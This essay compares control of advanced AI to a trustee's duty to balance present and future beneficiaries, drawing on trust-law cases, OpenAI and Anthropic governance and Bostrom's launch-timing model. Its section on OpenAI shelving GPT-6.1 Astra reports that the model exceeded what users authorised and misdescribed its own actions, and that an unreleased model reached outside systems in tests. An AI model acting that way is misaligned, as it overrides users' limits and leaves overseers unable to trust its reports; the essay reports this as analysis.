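# Impartiality between present AI benefits and future generations' safety

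## What does a trustee owe to people paid now and people paid later?

In a trust, one party, the trustee, holds and manages property for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries, on terms set by the person who created the trust, the settlor. Many trusts pay one person for life and then pass the property to someone else, so a single fund has to serve people who want different things from it. The trustee of such a fund has a duty of impartiality, which means acting fairly between the beneficiaries, with due regard to their different interests. A steward, meaning whoever controls the development or release of advanced AI, faces a similar division between people who are ill, ageing or poor now, whom fast deployment might help, and everyone who may come later, whom a slower pace might protect.

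A man might leave his investments on trust to pay the income to his widow for life and then transfer the investments to his grandchildren. The widow is the income beneficiary, or in English law the life tenant, and the grandchildren are the remaindermen. The investments are the capital, which American lawyers call principal. The British government's explanatory notes to the *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013* compare capital to a tree and income to its fruit, so an office block is the tree and its rent is the fruit.

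### How one investment choice divides the beneficiaries

Suppose the fund is £1,000,000 and the widow lives for twenty years. If the trustee buys bonds that pay 5 per cent, she receives £50,000 a year and the grandchildren eventually receive £1,000,000. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, that sum will buy what about £554,000 buys today. If the trustee instead buys shares that pay a 2 per cent dividend and grow by 4 per cent a year, the grandchildren receive about £2.19 million, but the widow starts on £20,000 a year and gets only about £42,000 in her twentieth year. The shares earn more in total, but that doesn't settle which investment the trustee should choose, because the widow receives none of the capital growth.

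A dispute of this kind reached a New Jersey court in 1944, and CALI's *Duty of Impartiality*, a chapter in an American casebook, reprints the judgment. Frederick Hemsley had died in 1915 and left a trust that began with $3,075,000. His widow, by then 87, took two-thirds of the income and his daughter, Mrs Gillmore, took the rest. After their deaths the capital would go to Mrs Gillmore's three children, or to the children of any who had died before her. The trustee held tax-free bonds worth about $212,000 more than their face value, and it asked the court whether to sell them. A sale would have turned the gain into capital, but it would also have replaced untaxed income with taxed income. On the family's figures, the widow would have lost 58 per cent of her after-tax income and the daughter 46 per cent.

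The widow, the daughter and the three adult grandchildren all opposed the sale. The five great-grandchildren, the youngest aged two, might inherit one day but could not speak for themselves, so the court appointed a guardian and a lawyer for them. Vice Chancellor Sooy, the judge, thought that the experts would all have told a private investor to sell, depending on his tax bracket, and that some had not understood what difference the trust made. He believed a sale would benefit only the great-grandchildren, who might never inherit anything, entirely at the others' expense.

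Both sides in that case accepted the rule in the *Restatement of the Law of Trusts*, a summary of American law that judges often rely on. The rule requires a trustee to provide a reasonable income for the income beneficiary and to take care to preserve the property for the remainderman. A trustee need not endanger the capital to produce a larger income, but it must not sacrifice income to increase the capital. The remainderman therefore has a strong claim that the trustee keep the capital safe and a much weaker claim that the trustee make it grow. Inflation makes these claims harder to separate, because a fund must grow in money terms just to keep its purchasing power.

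### The duty in American law

The usual American wording of the duty comes from section 803 of the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Trust Code* (2000), a model statute recommended to every state. If a trust has two or more beneficiaries, the trustee must act impartially in investing, managing and distributing the property, "giving due regard to the beneficiaries' respective interests". The Arizona Legislature's *Impartiality* section reproduces section 803, and the Maine Legislature's *Impartiality* section is the same in substance.

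A trustee can be impartial without paying beneficiaries equal amounts. No one can make equal payments when one beneficiary has a right to income for life and another has a right to capital at an unknown date. Pennsylvania's statute, as quoted in FindLaw's *Impartiality*, does not require trustees to treat beneficiaries equally, but they must treat them "equitably in light of the purposes of the trust". Lorman's *Trust Administration in Illinois* quotes a comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Trusts* that calls equating impartiality with equality "overly simplistic, and therefore misleading".

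The phrase about the purposes of the trust also lets the settlor favour one side. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Impartiality* section, equitable treatment takes account of any sign that the settlor intended to prefer one or more beneficiaries. For example, in the trusts at issue in the Supreme Court of New Hampshire's *Hodges v. Johnson* (2017), the settlor told his trustees to treat his wife as the primary beneficiary and to put her "welfare, enjoyment, and comfort" above conserving the fund for others. He also said they did not have to equalise payments.

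The same case shows that a trustee with power to prefer some beneficiaries must still consider the others before using it. The developer fell out with a son and two stepchildren, and a trustee then signed documents to move the trust property into new trusts that left them out, which is known as decanting. The trustees had very wide discretion over who received what, and the trial judge did not find that they had acted in bad faith. But he set the transfers aside because they had not considered the interests they were cutting off at all, and the Supreme Court of New Hampshire upheld his decision.

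### The duty in English law

English judges developed the duty case by case. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists several names for it in its report *Capital and Income in Trusts* (2009), including the duty of even-handedness and the duty to keep a fair balance. Trustees must not favour one beneficiary or class of beneficiaries over another when they use their powers. As in America, the settlor's terms come first. The Commission's earlier consultation paper, also called *Capital and Income in Trusts* (2004), proposed that a settlor should be free to modify or exclude the duty, expressly or by necessary implication, and the great majority of those who replied on the point agreed.

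The law is less clear about what counts as a fair balance. In 2004 the Law Commission found it "somewhat surprising" that courts had so rarely had to decide. It advised against a statutory list of relevant factors, partly because it feared that trustees would consider only the factors listed. Trustees must take into account what is relevant and ignore what is not, but they may decide how much weight to give each factor as long as they do not act capriciously. Two honest trustees with the same fund and the same family could therefore reach different answers, and a court would not overrule either.

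The trustee's standard of care dates from *Re Whiteley*, an 1886 Court of Appeal case. The ordinary test was whether a trustee had managed the trust as a prudent man of business would manage his own affairs. Lord Justice Lindley accepted this test but added that a trustee invests for people who will enjoy the money in the future as well as for the person who draws the income now. The trustee must therefore take the care a prudent man would take when investing "for the benefit of other people for whom he felt morally bound to provide". Lord Justice Cotton likewise said that a trustee may not give up some of the later beneficiaries' safety for a larger present income, though a man with only himself to consider reasonably may. Lindley's words were still the starting point in the England and Wales Court of Appeal's *Nestle v National Westminster Bank* (1992), the leading modern case on how a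 trustee should invest for successive beneficiaries.

### Nestle v National Westminster Bank

William Nestle died in 1922. He left about £50,000 after debts, legacies and tax, with a bank as trustee. His widow was to have the family home for life and £1,500 a year free of tax. His sons George and John would each have the income from half of what remained, and the capital would then pass to their children. John had one daughter, Georgina, born in 1942. George had no children, so when John died in 1986 she became entitled to everything that was left.

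Miss Nestle received £269,203. In the meantime the cost of living had risen twentyfold, so it would have taken £1 million to match what her grandfather left. An index of share prices had risen by 5,203 per cent, and a fund that had kept pace with it would have been worth £2.6 million. Some money had properly left the fund over the years, but not enough to explain the gap. She sued the bank, and at its highest her case was that the fund should have been worth more than £1.8 million.

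Much of what Miss Nestle alleged was true. The bank had misread the will's investment clause, believed for decades that it could buy only a narrow range of shares, and never took legal advice. Lord Justice Staughton found that between 1922 and 1959 it made only one change of investment on its own initiative, although the original 53 holdings included Chinese government bonds. All the shares in the fund that supported the widow's annuity were in banks and insurance companies. After the widow died in 1960, her sons, who lived abroad for most or all of the following years, pressed for British government bonds whose income was free of British tax for non-residents. The bank gave way to a considerable extent. Miss Nestle argued that it had favoured the sons, her father and uncle, at her expense.

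Mr Justice Hoffmann, who tried the case in 1988, dismissed the claim. Traditionally, a trustee must hold the scales equally between income beneficiary and remainderman. Hoffmann preferred to say that trustees must "act fairly" when an investment decision may affect classes of beneficiary differently, because scales weigh known quantities and investment rests on predictions. A trustee who buys a share knows its price today but can only estimate what it will pay or fetch later. A result that favours one side is therefore weak evidence that the decision was unfair when the trustee made it. On appeal, Staughton saw no significant difference between "fairly" and "impartially", and Lord Justice Dillon found it unnecessary to compare the two formulas.

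All three appeal judges agreed that the claim failed, though none of them thought well of the bank. Incompetence alone did not entitle Miss Nestle to compensation; she had to prove that a proper trustee would have acted differently and that the fund had lost money as a result. She could not prove this for the years before 1960, because shares had seemed risky in the 1920s and 1930s, there had been no overall inflation between 1921 and 1938, and experts on both sides accepted that bank and insurance shares had looked the safest at the time. Dillon also refused to treat the share index as the standard for a prudent trustee, since 12 growth funds had beaten it and 21 had fallen short between 1974 and 1986. Staughton gave share averages more weight, and would have been inclined to base compensation on the average performance of ordinary shares if he had found that the bank breached its duty in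 how it balanced the fund after 1960.

For the later period, Staughton thought that trustees should normally have left more than three-quarters of such a fund in shares. The bank escaped liability because the government bonds that the sons wanted were exempt from the duty payable on their deaths, so the policy that raised the sons' income also protected Miss Nestle's capital. The exempt bonds in John's share were worth £123,700 when he died, and taxable investments would have needed to be worth £259,953 to leave her the same amount. On these figures, the apparent transfer from the later beneficiary to the earlier one cost her little or nothing.

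Staughton also said that a trustee does not commit a breach of trust merely because the fund loses real value. Preserving that value will sometimes be impossible, he said, and at other times will take "extraordinary skill or luck". A remainderman is therefore entitled to a trustee who takes proper care of her interest, but if inflation erodes the fund despite that care, she bears the loss. The decision should not be read as approval of what the bank did, because the outcome owed a good deal to the burden of proof. The claimant had to show, 64 years after the trust began, what a better trustee would have bought.

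### May a trustee take account of who needs the money?

In a passage of the England and Wales Court of Appeal decision that lawyers still argue about, Staughton imagined an income beneficiary "living in penury" and a remainderman who was already wealthy. He thought it common sense that the trustee could then favour income, though not necessarily seek the highest possible income at the expense of capital. The trustee should verify the facts first. He added that family ties might count too. George was only Miss Nestle's uncle, and she would have received nothing from his share if he had left a child, so Staughton thought the bank could reasonably have favoured income during George's lifetime.

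None of this decided the case, because the bank had no reliable information about anyone's wealth. It once sent an official to Cyprus to interview John, who gave conflicting answers. He turned out to own £330,000 of investments in Guernsey and a substantial English estate. A trustee who believed his complaints and gave him more income would have helped a rich man at his daughter's expense.

A more basic objection is that the settlor has already decided who gets the income and who gets the capital, and a trustee who shifts value towards the needier side is remaking that decision. When the Law Commission consulted on the question, Mr Justice Lloyd thought that a settlor who wants need to count should give the trustees an express discretion to consider it. Banks that act as trustees warned of quarrels within families. The Trust Law Committee, a group of specialists, disagreed, saying that trustees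 "are not mechanical administrators of an impersonal fund of investments" and that many would find a beneficiary's circumstances impossible to ignore. Just over half of respondents thought that personal circumstances should count when trustees choose investments. The *Trusts (Capital and Income) Act 2013*, which came out of the Commission's work, left the point to the courts.

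## In what ways is control of advanced AI like a trust, and in what ways not?

Comparing control of advanced AI to a trust is useful because a steward of AI, like a trustee, makes lasting decisions for people who cannot take part in them. But a company that develops AI does not become a trustee merely because its decisions affect other people. The comparison is weakest on trust property, since nobody entrusted humanity's future to a steward and no single steward controls it.

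### Who and what would fill each role

The steward fits the role of trustee fairly well. A company that has trained a powerful model decides whether and when others may use it, and knows more about it than outsiders do. But a trustee legally owns the trust property, while a steward owns only the model.

People alive now, especially those who are ill, old or poor, correspond to the income beneficiaries of a trust, and people who come later correspond to the remaindermen. But a court can identify the widow and grandchildren who benefit from a family trust, and it cannot identify all of humanity, so a charitable trust is a closer match. *We Do Not Hold the Earth in Trust* (Gaba, 2003) explains that a charitable trust may serve an undefined group and last indefinitely, and that public officials can enforce it. However, comparing AI to a charitable trust weakens the argument for impartiality,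 because a charity usually has no income beneficiaries and remaindermen whose claims its trustees must balance.

The trust's income would be what AI yields now, such as cures, wealth and services, and its capital would be a humanity that survives and governs itself. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, draws a similar contrast. It lists faster scientific discovery and help in finding treatments among AI's present benefits, then calls for preserving "humanity's control over its own future".

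It is forced to compare humanity's survival to a trust's capital and cures to its income. In a family trust the capital produces the income, but cures would come from AI, not from humanity's survival as such. AI is more like an investment the trustee is considering, which would raise the income and might endanger the capital. It might also protect the capital, for instance by helping to defend against a new pathogen.

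The other difficulty with the analogy is that benefits such as cures are not used up when people receive them. If the widow spends £50,000, the grandchildren can never have it, whereas a cure found for today's patients remains available to later ones. Suppose that caution delays a cure from 2030 to 2035. People who die of the disease in those five years lose everything the cure could have given them, while people born in 2040 lose almost nothing. Later people therefore have little reason to object to early benefits as such, though they do have reason to object to the risk taken to get them early.

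The settlor has no obvious counterpart at all, and lawyers have argued about that gap since well before anyone applied the idea to AI.

### The planetary trust

Edith Brown Weiss, an American scholar of international law, extended the idea of a trust to the whole planet in a 1984 article and a 1989 book. She described each generation as both a beneficiary of the natural and cultural inheritance it receives and a trustee of that inheritance for later generations. The trust's purpose is to sustain the welfare of future generations, and she drew two duties from it. Each generation must conserve later people's options, by preserving biological and cultural diversity and non-renewable resources, and must pass on an environment in no worse condition than it received. The duty to conserve options would count against releasing an AI system that might permanently take decisions away from humans, even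 if the system made everyone richer.

Gaba, a law professor, found the image of a trust appealing but thought it explained little. The Earth has no settlor, so nobody has laid down what its trustees must do. Brown Weiss's answer was that each generation implicitly declares itself a trustee. Gaba replied that the declaration itself would then be the source of the duty, and the trust would add nothing. He wrote that he believed he had moral obligations to his dog, but he did not hold his assets in trust for it. He argued that, at its worst, the reasoning is circular, because it bases future people's rights on a trust whose purpose is to protect those rights.

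He is right that the comparison cannot prove that anyone owes anything to later people, since that takes an ethical argument. But someone who already accepts such a duty still has to carry it out when it conflicts with the needs of the living, and trust lawyers have long experience with that problem. Brown Weiss herself looked to trust law for general guidelines and thought it would be wrong to import the details.

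Gaba doubted that even the guidelines would help. A trustee may usually sell one asset and buy another, so a generation that burned its oil to build an economy could claim to have exchanged one kind of wealth for another. He also thought that a duty to give "due regard" to the future had no content. But the duty has some content, because in *Hodges v. Johnson* the New Hampshire courts undid transfers by trustees who had not considered the people they were cutting off. A steward who never considered later people would fail the same test. Gaba's complaint still holds in one respect, because the test does not specify how much weight later people should get.

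In September 2024, the 193 member states of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations, which is not legally binding. *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (Yusuf, Mueller-Kaler and Lozano-Jaramillo) describes it as a shared framework of principles, commitments and actions to protect the wellbeing and opportunities of people who will be born over the next century and those who will grow up into today's institutions. On the same day, the member states adopted a Global Digital Compact, and one of its five objectives concerns the governance of AI. Both texts are annexes to the Pact for the Future, but no one had yet tried to reconcile them.

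Yusuf and colleagues propose a Global AI Foresight Network and an Earth Stewardship Initiative. They want international bodies to work through several possible futures for AI, watch for early signs of trouble, and plan backwards from the outcomes they want. This would help a steward learn what later people might face. It would not help much when technological progress and future needs really conflict, because Yusuf and colleagues assume that good planning can reconcile them and so give no rule for cases where it can't.

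Some countries have officials who represent future generations. Hungary set up a parliamentary commissioner for future generations in 2007, and a 2015 Welsh law created a commissioner who advises public bodies and reviews whether they have considered the long-term effects of their decisions. These officials do roughly what the court's guardian did for the great-grandchildren in the Hemsley case.

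### What AI developers have said they owe

OpenAI used the language of trusteeship in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles: "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another's interests ahead of their own. The Charter has a section on long-term safety, but it does not mention future generations or include guidance on weighing them against people alive now.

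Some of OpenAI's duties are legal. It began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit corporation, and in October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public purpose) controlled by the nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object, subject to conditions. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the nonprofit's directors owe fiduciary duties to the nonprofit, its mission and its "public beneficiaries". The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies those beneficiaries as "all of humanity" and names the state's attorney general as their representative. In this respect OpenAI's position is very close to that of a charitable trust.

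On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if the model falls within the company's own risk limits. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit appoints and removes the company's directors through special Class N shares, and would keep that power even if it sold its 26 per cent stake.

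These terms resemble a trustee's duty of loyalty much more than the duty of impartiality. They put humanity ahead of investors but don't cover conflicts between the interests of people alive now and those of future generations. Critics doubt that the terms secure even loyalty. According to the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card*, only two of the nonprofit's 11 directors do not also sit on the company's board.

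OpenAI also has more say over its own mission than a trustee normally has over the terms of a trust. Its nonprofit may consent to a change in the company's mission after giving California's attorney general 21 days' notice. The Fletcher School found that OpenAI's tax filing for 2022 described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity", while a filing from late 2025 leaves out "safely". A tax form does not govern a nonprofit, however, and the mission for which OpenAI was incorporated still includes safe development, according to the Delaware Department of Justice.

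In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive published a newer set of principles. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeated the mission but not the statement about fiduciary duty. Altman wrote that he could imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", where empowerment means letting people do more with AI and resilience means society's defences against the risks. This is close to a trustee's choice between income and capital, but Altman did not explain how OpenAI would make that choice or whether it would consider people not yet born.

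A court could have ruled in 2026 on whether OpenAI's leaders had broken a charitable trust. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused fellow co-founders Altman and Greg Brockman of abandoning its founding mission and profiting from the change. He wanted $150 billion in damages to go to a charitable trust (Fortune, 2026). The jury found that he had sued too late and the judge agreed, so the central questions went undecided (Michigan Public, 2026).

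Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has an actual trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company announced it in 2023 with the same purpose as its own, the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. "Long-term" suggests concern for future generations, but the purpose does not mention them or specify how much weight their interests should get. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the trust could appoint a majority of the directors, while the founders kept 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters.

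Power over a board may be weaker than a trustee's power over a fund. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors pressed hard for his return, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

The law therefore covers part of what these companies have promised. Directors of OpenAI's nonprofit have legal duties to its mission, and a public official can enforce them. None of these documents includes a duty to balance the interests of living people and later generations fairly. The claim that a steward has such a duty is a moral one. Trust law can help work out what the duty involves but cannot make it binding.

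### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) reports that the model could carry out more complex tasks with less human help. On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026).

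Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it kept to what users had authorised and one of whether it described its actions truthfully. A model that both oversteps its instructions and misreports what it did is harder to supervise than a model with only one of these faults.

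OpenAI had already slowed down once that summer, when it paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in August while it strengthened its safeguards. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) links the pause to an unreleased model that had gained access to outside systems during internal tests.

*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards: isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against misuse and misbehaviour after release. OpenAI also acknowledged that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. By then it had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the public had waited only weeks for a successor.

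In trust terms, OpenAI gave up a little income to reduce a risk. But the reported reasons would have justified the same decision even if there were no later generations, because a model that deceives people and exceeds its instructions endangers its present users. The episode is good evidence that a developer will sometimes accept a delay and its commercial cost, but not of how OpenAI would choose if a release was expected to greatly benefit people alive today and its risks fell mainly on later generations.

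Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agreed with scrapping the model but was alarmed that the decision was OpenAI's. A company profits from having the best model on the market, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. A trustee with a personal stake in a decision would raise the same concern, but beneficiaries can take a trustee to court. Jackson wanted governments to have the power to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

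### The living as co-owners

Unlike a widow with a life interest, who has no claim to the capital, people alive now do have a claim, because the capital here includes their own lives and their power to govern themselves. Gaba similarly argues that the present generation is a beneficiary of the planet as well as its trustee, that it is as entitled to benefit as any later generation, and that it could even claim payment for its work as trustee. He also quotes other legal scholars, Daniel Farber and Paul Hemmersbaugh, who would not necessarily call it irresponsible for extremely rich parents to leave their children only moderately rich.

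These arguments weaken the claim that the living must hand on everything they received, but they do much less to justify risking a catastrophe. Owning part of a house entitles someone to live in it, but not to burn it down. The example of the rich parents supports leaving later people less wealth, which is very different from leaving them no say over their lives or leaving no later people at all. It is harder to settle whether people who may never exist can own a share of anything.

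Unlike the income beneficiary of a trust, people alive today would share in the loss if AI caused a catastrophe. A widow living on a trust's income can press for higher payments knowing that her grandchildren will bear the loss, but a steward who releases a dangerous system exposes today's patients along with everyone else. The self-interest of the living therefore gives later people some protection. That protection is incomplete because a person of 85 with an incurable illness might have one year to lose and many to gain, and might reasonably accept a gamble that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse. Neither has a selfish reason to count the lives of people born after 2150. The risk that living people would accept for their own sake depends partly on what they would lose by waiting, and there is no reason to expect it to match the risk that would be best for later generations.

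### Rivals who will build anyway

A trustee can protect a fund from a risky investment by turning it down, but a steward who holds back a risky AI model may achieve nothing, because a competitor can release a similar one. Jackson thought that the companies trailing OpenAI and Anthropic, including Google and Meta, had huge incentives to push past safety concerns. OpenAI has itself argued that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to the summary of its 30 November post in ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

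The objection is correct but incomplete, because the chance that a rival will release a similar model reduces the benefits of release as well as the benefits of restraint. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival will release an equally useful and equally dangerous model at the same time. Suppose also that two such models are no more dangerous than one. If the steward holds back, the risk falls only from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent, but patients also lose the benefits in only 20 per cent of cases, because in the rest the rival provides them. Both the reduction in risk and the loss to patients are a fifth of what they would be without the rival, so the balance between present and later people does not change. Rivals mainly change the steward's own position, because it loses customers either way.

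The balance does shift if the rivals are more careless, because a cautious company that drops out may leave the field to them, which could increase the danger. But staying in the race can also increase the danger, since a company that hurries to stay ahead gives its rivals a reason to hurry. A steward therefore can't use the existence of rivals as a general excuse. It would have to show that its own release makes the outcome safer, and it has a financial interest in believing that it does.

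OpenAI offered one remedy in its Charter. It promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. Altman's 2026 principles do not repeat this promise, although they allow for periods of collaboration with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further.

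More recently, Lehane (2026) wrote on OpenAI's behalf, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that work inside individual laboratories would not be enough and that developers needed shared standards for when to slow down or stop. He also said that OpenAI would slow or stop work on systems it could not adequately safeguard. Rules that bind every developer would suit OpenAI commercially, because they would stop competitors from profiting when it holds back. They would also bring each steward closer to a trustee's position, because refusing a risk would then protect the capital from it.

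## How much risk would be worth taking if only people alive now counted?

If only people alive now counted, their self-interest would still limit how much risk of an AI catastrophe they should accept, but the limit may be high, because they will all die eventually without AI too. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate this limit in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He is known for arguing that humanity's long-term survival matters enormously, but here he takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might come to exist, for later work.

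Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence, or AI far more capable than humans, to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have an operation. The operation might kill her at once, but without it she can expect to live only several more months. She could also wait for a better surgeon and risk dying first. Bostrom rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette because someone who refuses to play stays healthy, while about 170,000 people already die every day.

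### Launch now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he gives the average person 40 more years, based on a global life expectancy of about 73 and a median age a little over 30. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That risk is about 0.07 per cent a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when

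(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 per cent.

The limit is so high because of the 1,400 years. If people could expect 60 more years with superintelligence instead of 40 without it, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If life also got better, so that each year after the launch was worth two of today's years, the limit would be 67 per cent. It would be 93 per cent if each year was worth ten.

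The calculation also assumes that everyone gets the longer life. If only one person in ten did and the rest still had 40 years, average life expectancy after a safe launch would be 176 years. The limit would therefore still be 77 per cent, but nine people in ten would be taking that risk for no extra years.

Death is the worst outcome in these figures. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong aims might not kill everyone, so the tolerable risk of building such a system could be even higher, plausibly 100 per cent on his assumptions. This assumes that the survivors would have lives worth living. If failure instead meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after success would be good, the limit would fall from 97 to 49 per cent.

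### When to stop waiting

A steward can also launch later, after safety research has reduced the risk. Let m0 be the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 the rate after a successful one. Let P be the current risk that a launch would kill everyone, and let that risk fall at a relative rate k.

For someone still alive, each year of waiting adds a year of ordinary life. It also brings a chance m0 of dying before the launch, which would cost her the years she could expect from it, (1 − P)/m1. In return, the risk falls by kP, which is worth kP/m1 years to her. Strictly, these are rates at a single moment, but they show when waiting pays:

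1 + kP/m1 > m0(1 − P)/m1

Multiplying by m1 and collecting the terms in P gives P > (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k). The best time to launch is therefore when the risk has fallen to

P* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k)

An appendix to the paper gives the same rule as a waiting time. If the risk starts at P0, the best wait is (1/k) × ln(P0/P*) years, or zero if P0 is already below P*.

This example uses Bostrom's death rates of 1/40 and 1/1,400, and a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth of its current level each year (k ≈ 0.105). At the start, waiting gains 74 expected years of life per year of delay through lower risk and loses 17.5 through the chance of dying first. The gain shrinks as the risk falls, because there is less risk left to remove. Gains and losses balance when the risk reaches 18.6 per cent, which by the formula takes 9.4 years. The paper's table also gives 9.4 years for this case,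 but it does not give the risk at launch.

By that time 21 per cent of the people alive at the start would have died, and the launch would have a 19 per cent chance of killing the rest. An expected 64 per cent would reach the longer life, compared with 50 per cent if the steward launched at once. Average life expectancy would be about 910 years instead of 700. Waiting 30 years would cut the risk to 2 per cent, but more than half of today's people would already be dead, and life expectancy would be about 670 years, worse than with an immediate launch.

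But a moderately longer wait would do the living fairly little harm. Launching after about 20 years instead of nine would reduce their life expectancy by a tenth and cut the risk of extinction from 19 to 6 per cent. Someone who gave later people even modest weight might well accept the longer wait, and counting them in full could justify a much longer one.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) had already found a similar gap. In that model, humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept higher risks. This worried Binder because it meant that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce existential risk.

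The table below combines waiting times from the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* with the launch risks that the formula gives.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk is | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
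| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when safety research is very fast, because it soon does its work, and also when it is very slow, because waiting achieves little. A steward who thought that safety research was getting nowhere would therefore launch immediately at a risk of 80 per cent. This follows from counting only the living, who gain nothing from a safe launch after their deaths. (The paper's table also gives 14.3 years for a risk that starts at 95 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year. That looks like a misprint, because the formula gives about 31.)

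As long as the new lifespan is very long, its exact length hardly affects the timing. If people stopped dying, the launch risk in the main example would rise only from 18.6 to 19.2 per cent. But if superintelligence added just 20 years, the launch risk would fall to 6 per cent and the wait would roughly double, to 19.5 years. So even by Bostrom's own formula, anyone who doubts that AI would end ageing should favour a much longer wait.

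### Impatience, better lives and risk aversion

Bostrom then allows for pure time preference, giving a benefit less weight only because it comes later. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The risk limit for launching now or never falls from 97 to 44 per cent, and the wait in the main example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Discounting supports more caution here because most of the extra life lies centuries away, while a failed launch would take away the next few decades. In this model people discount only their own later years, so it leaves open whether a steward may discount the lives of later people.

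If life after the launch is much better as well as longer, impatience can instead shorten the wait, because waiting delays the improvement. With life twice as good, the wait is 6.7 years at a discount rate of 3 per cent and 5.7 years at 5 per cent. With life ten times as good and a 3 per cent rate, it is 4.1 years. However good life became, nobody in this example should launch at a risk above 34 per cent, because a better outcome is also a reason to improve the odds of getting it.

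Few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. Bostrom represents this reluctance with a standard formula in which each extra year adds less value than the one before:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ)

Here x is the number of remaining years, adjusted for quality and discounted, and a higher γ means more risk aversion. He uses a γ of 0.26, a typical value from health economics. With life twice as good and a 3 per cent discount rate, this γ lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years and lowers the risk at launch from about 25 to 21 per cent.

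That is still quite a bold attitude to the risk of death. Someone with a γ of 0.26 would refuse the coin toss but accept a 40 per cent chance of dying immediately to double the value of her remaining life. The most cautious value Bostrom tries with this formula, 0.35, lowers the figure only to 36 per cent. Many people would surely refuse that gamble too, and for them the paper's waits are too short.

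### Pausing once the system exists

Bostrom expects safety research to progress much faster once researchers have the actual system to study, and then to slow as they run short of easy improvements. In one scenario, the system already exists and the risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for five more years and 2 per cent after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent.

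These lengths are the points at which the assumed phases end, so they are only as reliable as the guesses about the phases. The general conclusion, that a pause achieves most just after the system becomes available, depends less on the exact numbers. Even so, a pause of 1.3 years would reduce a 50 per cent risk only to 26 per cent.

Bostrom sums up his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that it is best to build the system quickly, then be ready to slow down before deploying it. Suppose the system is five years away, a launch today would carry a 50 per cent risk, and safety research reduces that risk by 5 per cent a year until the system exists. If a steward could have the system immediately, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to take it and then pause for 1.3 years before launching. The risk at launch would be 26 per cent, compared with 20 per cent if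 the steward had taken the full five years and then paused, but the benefits would come five years sooner.

That plan is dangerous if the pause might not happen. If rivals forced the steward to launch as soon as the system was ready, hurrying would mean a 50 per cent risk now, while taking five years would reduce it to 39 per cent even without a pause. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is a few months ahead.

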